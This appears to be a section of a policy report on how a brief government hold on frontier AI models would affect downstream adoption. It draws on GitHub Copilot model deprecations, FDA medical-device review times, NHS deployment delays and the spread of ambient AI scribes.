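The notice customers get varies. GitHub gave business customers 60 days' warning before it changed Copilot's base model on 17 May. It said then that GPT-4.1 would stay available "for the time being", but removed it on 1 June (GitHub, *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026), 75 days after announcing the new base model. The bank with the 90-day review would have had to start its review before the announcement to approve a replacement in time.

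GitHub, in partnership with OpenAI, has promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex available for 12 months, which gives such a bank much more time. If its review takes three months, the bank can use the model for the other nine, though it should begin reviewing a successor no later than the sixth month of use. GitHub can't make the same promise for a model whose developer won't agree to keep running it, and the promise doesn't cover individual subscribers.

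Retiring a model can also create regulatory work, even when no rule caused the retirement. For example, if the Milan recruitment firm's model were retired after December 2027, the firm would have to go through a new round of EU AI Act checks.

### How little companies disclose about use

Bengio and colleagues found that the public knows little about how developers deploy their most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also described "systemic opacity" in the industry and said information is lacking in several areas, including models' effects after release. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets, but a total for each model would reveal little about any individual customer.

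The available figures are usually too broad to show switching between models. Microsoft says more than 100,000 organisations build on its AI platform, but that total includes firms using old, new and open-weight models. OpenAI reported in April that over 85% of its staff used Codex every week, but its own employees aren't typical customers, and the figure doesn't separate one model from another.

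Product makers have better data than they publish. GitHub chose GPT-5.3-Codex for long-term support partly because business customers kept a high share of the code it wrote, but gave no figure. GitHub could also report what share of Copilot requests went to each new model in the weeks after its release, and how many organisations had turned it on. Both numbers would be useful because a few companies can generate a large share of requests while most others haven't started using the model. GitHub would need to count requests for which Copilot chose the model automatically separately, since they don't show that a customer decided to switch.

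Without such data, nobody can say how many people a short delay affects. Suppose that 5% of Copilot's business customers would have started using GPT-5.6 within 13 days of its original release date. The hold would have delayed those customers' access to the model. The other 95% would have lost nothing during those days, although some might have started their own reviews later as a result.

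## Medical software

A coding tool can offer a frontier model the day it comes out, but software that helps diagnose or treat patients often takes years to reach routine use. Most of that time passes after the model becomes generally available, while the product maker seeks authorisation and hospitals check, buy and install the product. A two-week hold on the developer would add less than 3% to the waits that researchers have measured, even if no work could start during the hold. Software that only drafts a doctor's notes avoids much of this process and has spread about as quickly as coding assistants.

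### When software counts as a medical device

A product maker first has to work out whether its software is legally a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The same frontier model can therefore be part of a medical device in one product but not in another.

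US law leaves software that supports medical decisions outside the device rules if it meets all four of these criteria:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals;
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and guidelines;
- it supports a health professional, not a patient;
- the professional can check the basis for its recommendation.

A tool that reads a patient's record and suggests a blood test to the doctor might qualify, but one that reads the X-ray itself would not. The last criterion is hard to apply to a language model, since the reasons the model gives may not be what produced its answer. FDA issued new guidance on the criteria in 2026. Some risk predictions that it would previously have regulated may now fall outside the rules, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

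Many companies design their products to avoid FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that companies were waiting for the FDA to explain what it would require, and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Review times don't reflect this effect of the rules, because they cover only the products that companies submit, not the ones they decided not to build.

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. From August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply to many of these products. European waiting times are harder to measure. The US FDA's list is one of the few public registries of authorised AI devices (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical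 Devices*).

### How long FDA's review takes

That list had 1,614 authorisations by the end of June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. The FDA granted 96% of the authorisations through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2024 figures below come from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and the longer-run figures come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

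| Route | Type of device | Median review, 2024 | Median review, 1995 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to an existing device | 151 days | 134 days |
| De Novo | New type, low to moderate risk | 372 days | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Not given | 349 days (four devices) |

The medians cover only successful applications and leave out the time the maker spent building and testing the device before applying. In 2024, the middle half of reviews took between 106 and 230 days, and the full range was 23 to 887 days.

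The first maker of a new type of device may have to take the slower De Novo route, but later makers can then use that device as their comparison. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created categories in which FDA later gave 181 clearances through 510(k). Based on the 2024 median review times, a company that lets a competitor go first spends about seven fewer months in review, which gives it a good reason to wait.

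### Whether FDA has authorised a language model

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Three months earlier, the company UpDoc had announced an FDA-cleared product with language models that talk to patients.

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the targets, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the software works out the next dose from the doctor's rules. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model. The maker compared UpDoc with an older insulin-dosing system and submitted usability tests, but no clinical studies.

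Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) offers a likely explanation, in which the language model handles the conversation and conventional code calculates the dose. FDA could then regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface, and the department's statement would be true of the part that makes the medical decision. Innolitics also thought the announcement might refer to a newer clearance that was not yet public. On the evidence available, FDA has probably cleared one device that contains a language model, but none in which a language model makes the clinical decision.

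The age of UpDoc's model is uncertain. Press reports in January 2024 said the company used GPT-4 and some Google models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If UpDoc still used the original version when FDA cleared the product on 23 December 2025, the model was 33 months old, but UpDoc may well have replaced it by then. FDA's public documents don't identify the model, so a hospital would have to ask the company.

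Other companies are at earlier stages:

| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, and a Radiology Partners subsidiary | Interpret chest X-rays and draft reports | Breakthrough designation |
| Harrison.ai | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
| Limbic | Gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone | In an FDA pilot, exempt from authorisation while it collects data |
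| Dexcom | Gives wellness advice based on glucose readings | On sale since 2024; company says it needed no submission |

A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) is therefore about a product that American hospitals can't yet buy for this use.

### From authorisation to the first patient

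A hospital can't tell from FDA authorisation how well a product will work on its own patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviewed every AI device that FDA had authorised by early December 2025 and found that only three had been tested on patient outcomes. Its automated search may have missed some studies, but it would have to have missed a great many for such testing to be common. A careful hospital therefore runs its own tests, and it also has to agree a contract, check how the product handles patient data, connect it to existing systems and train staff.

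*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports how long five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) took to introduce software that finds spinal fractures on existing scans. After signing the contract, the hospitals took 5 to 13 months to complete the data-protection checks. At four of them, another 7 to 12 months passed before the software analysed a first patient's scan, and the fifth withdrew. The causes of the delays included a shortage of IT staff and the need to coordinate outside suppliers.

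A larger NHS programme bought AI tools for chest scans and X-rays. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that officials expected to agree contracts by November 2023, but the three groups of hospitals that researchers followed closely signed theirs between March and September 2024. The tools were in use at 24 of 66 NHS trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025, and no rule on frontier models caused any of this delay.

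Adding FDA's median 510(k) review to the times at the NHS hospitals gives a total of 17 to 30 months. This combines two countries and assumes that the shortest or longest times fell at the same hospital, so it is only a rough guide. FDA review would account for between a sixth and three-tenths of that wait, and the hospital for the rest.

UpDoc followed a similar pattern. FDA took 85 days to review it, and the company announced its first deployments 184 days after clearance. A Stanford trial of an earlier voice-based system had begun in March 2021, more than five years before those deployments, and FDA's review took about 4% of that time.

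### Where "three to five additional years" comes from

Bengio and colleagues give a longer estimate. They write that AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training before widespread deployment. They cite only *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so the estimate can't reflect much experience with products built on modern language models.

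It still seems reasonable for diagnostic software. The 17 to 30 months above end when the first patient is seen at one hospital, and exclude the work before submission. UpDoc took about three and a half years to go from the end of the Stanford trial to its first deployments, and it is not yet widely used.

The three-to-five-year estimate is much less useful as a general figure for language models. It covers the period from when a system performs well in research, whereas integration delay starts when the developer releases the model. A company that builds on a frontier model also doesn't have to spend years collecting images and training its own model, though it still has to show that its product works. Since FDA has authorised at most one or two devices built this way, there are too few cases to calculate a typical delay. For products that need no authorisation, three to five years is clearly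 too long.

### Note-taking assistants

An ambient scribe records a consultation, with the patient's consent, and uses a language model to draft a note, which the doctor then edits and signs. In the United States, scribes that only draft notes have generally stayed outside the FDA's medical device rules, but one that also suggested a diagnosis might be covered. Other countries may classify scribes differently.

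AI scribes have spread quickly. In one health system, the share of outpatient consultations using a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the 16 months to December 2025, according to *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*. At one large American health system, more than 7,000 doctors used scribes in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months (*Beyond human ears*). *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes another American system that switched on a scribe for thousands of clinicians on a single day.

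Adoption was slower among British general practitioners. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs in which 14% used a scribe, 39% planned to start soon and 46% had no plans to. The 14% is a share of doctors and the Spanish figure is a share of consultations, so they are not directly comparable.

Device rules explain only part of the difference between scribes and diagnostic software. Doctors wanted scribes because they dislike paperwork, and the large suppliers of electronic records built scribes into software that hospitals already had. Doctors can also correct a bad note before signing it, which makes hospitals more willing to try the product.

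Moving quickly also had drawbacks. Of the 141 British doctors who used a scribe, 45 said it made errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications. These are doctors' own impressions, but they suggest that some products would have benefited from more testing.

### When the developer changes the model

The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the frontier model alone, according to the law firm Covington (2026). This creates a problem for a maker whose product depends on another company's API, because its tests apply to one version of the model, and the developer may retire that version or change its filters.

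Coding tools already face this problem, and medical review times make it worse. Suppose a developer promises to run a model for 12 months and then retires it, and a medical company is ready to submit its product on the first day. A median De Novo review would end a week after the model was retired. A median 510(k) review would leave 214 days, but the NHS hospitals above needed at least a year from contract to first patient. At that pace, the model would be retired before the product was used on a patient.

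The notice period can also be too short. If the developer gave 60 days' notice and the replacement needed a new 510(k) clearance, the product would have no authorised model for about three months, even if the maker applied on the day it received the notice.

A change to a model's filter can affect products even if the model isn't retired. When Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August, a medical product built on Fable 5 could have started answering questions about blood tests with a different model than before, even though its maker had changed nothing. A stricter filter could cause a product to fail FDA's proposed tests by making it refuse too many legitimate questions.

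The maker may not know that the model has changed. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that makers repeat a fixed test every night to detect changes. If a change affects 1% of answers, a test of 100 questions has a 63% chance of including at least one affected answer, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A language model's answers also vary between runs, so the maker would still have to work out whether a different answer was due to a change in the model.

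An open-weight model avoids both problems, though the copy that the maker keeps will fall further behind each year.

### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A device maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker seek approval for future changes when it first applies. The plan describes each change, its risks and how the maker will test it. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission, as FDA confirmed in its clearance letter to UpDoc. The maker must follow the plan exactly, according to a summary of the 2025 guidance on Mondaq, a legal news site.

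A hypothetical plan could let the maker switch to a newer language model if it picks out the correct blood sugar reading in at least 99.5% of 2,000 recorded conversations. If the test took two weeks, a maker given 60 days' notice of a model's retirement could replace it well before the deadline, instead of waiting for a 151-day review.

UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, additional languages and different ways of entering data, but not replacing the language model. It also requires the dose calculation to stay predictable. If UpDoc had to replace the model, it would need to judge whether the change was significant enough to require a new submission. It could argue that the model only collects information, but if the model recorded a spoken reading of 180 as 118, the code could work correctly and still produce the wrong dose.

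In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for advice on regulating these devices and does not itself change any rules. It acknowledges that such devices may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often". For updates by an outside developer, the options range from keeping an internal record to getting the FDA's permission first, with change plans as one possible mechanism, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, health-care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

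A plan works only if the model's developer gives the device maker enough warning of an update to carry it out. FDA therefore suggested that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, including a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. FDA recognised that developers have little incentive to take part. Device makers may have to negotiate notice periods themselves, which will be easier for large companies.

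FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could shorten the route to market and catch problems caused by later model changes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. If the evidence at authorisation is weaker, hospitals might also do more testing of their own, which would shift some of the delay to after authorisation.

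### What a hold on the developer would add

The table assumes that a government review holds back a frontier model and that no work on the medical product can start until the review ends.

| Wait without a hold | Days | Added by 14 days | Added by 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish scribe, growth to 31% of consultations | 487 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| FDA median plus fastest NHS times | 516 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
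| FDA median plus slowest NHS times | 912 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Three years | 1,095 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Five years | 1,825 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The actual effect should usually be smaller, because the maker can build much of the product with an older model during the hold. Even a full 30-day delay would be hard to notice among FDA review times, which differed by up to 124 days across the middle half of applications in 2024.

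If officials asked for a new filter during a two-week hold, repeating three months of clinical testing would delay the maker far longer than the hold itself. A hold could also hurt a product already in use. If a maker had 60 days to replace a retired model and the replacement it had chosen came out 30 days late, the maker would lose half that time and would probably have to switch to a different model.
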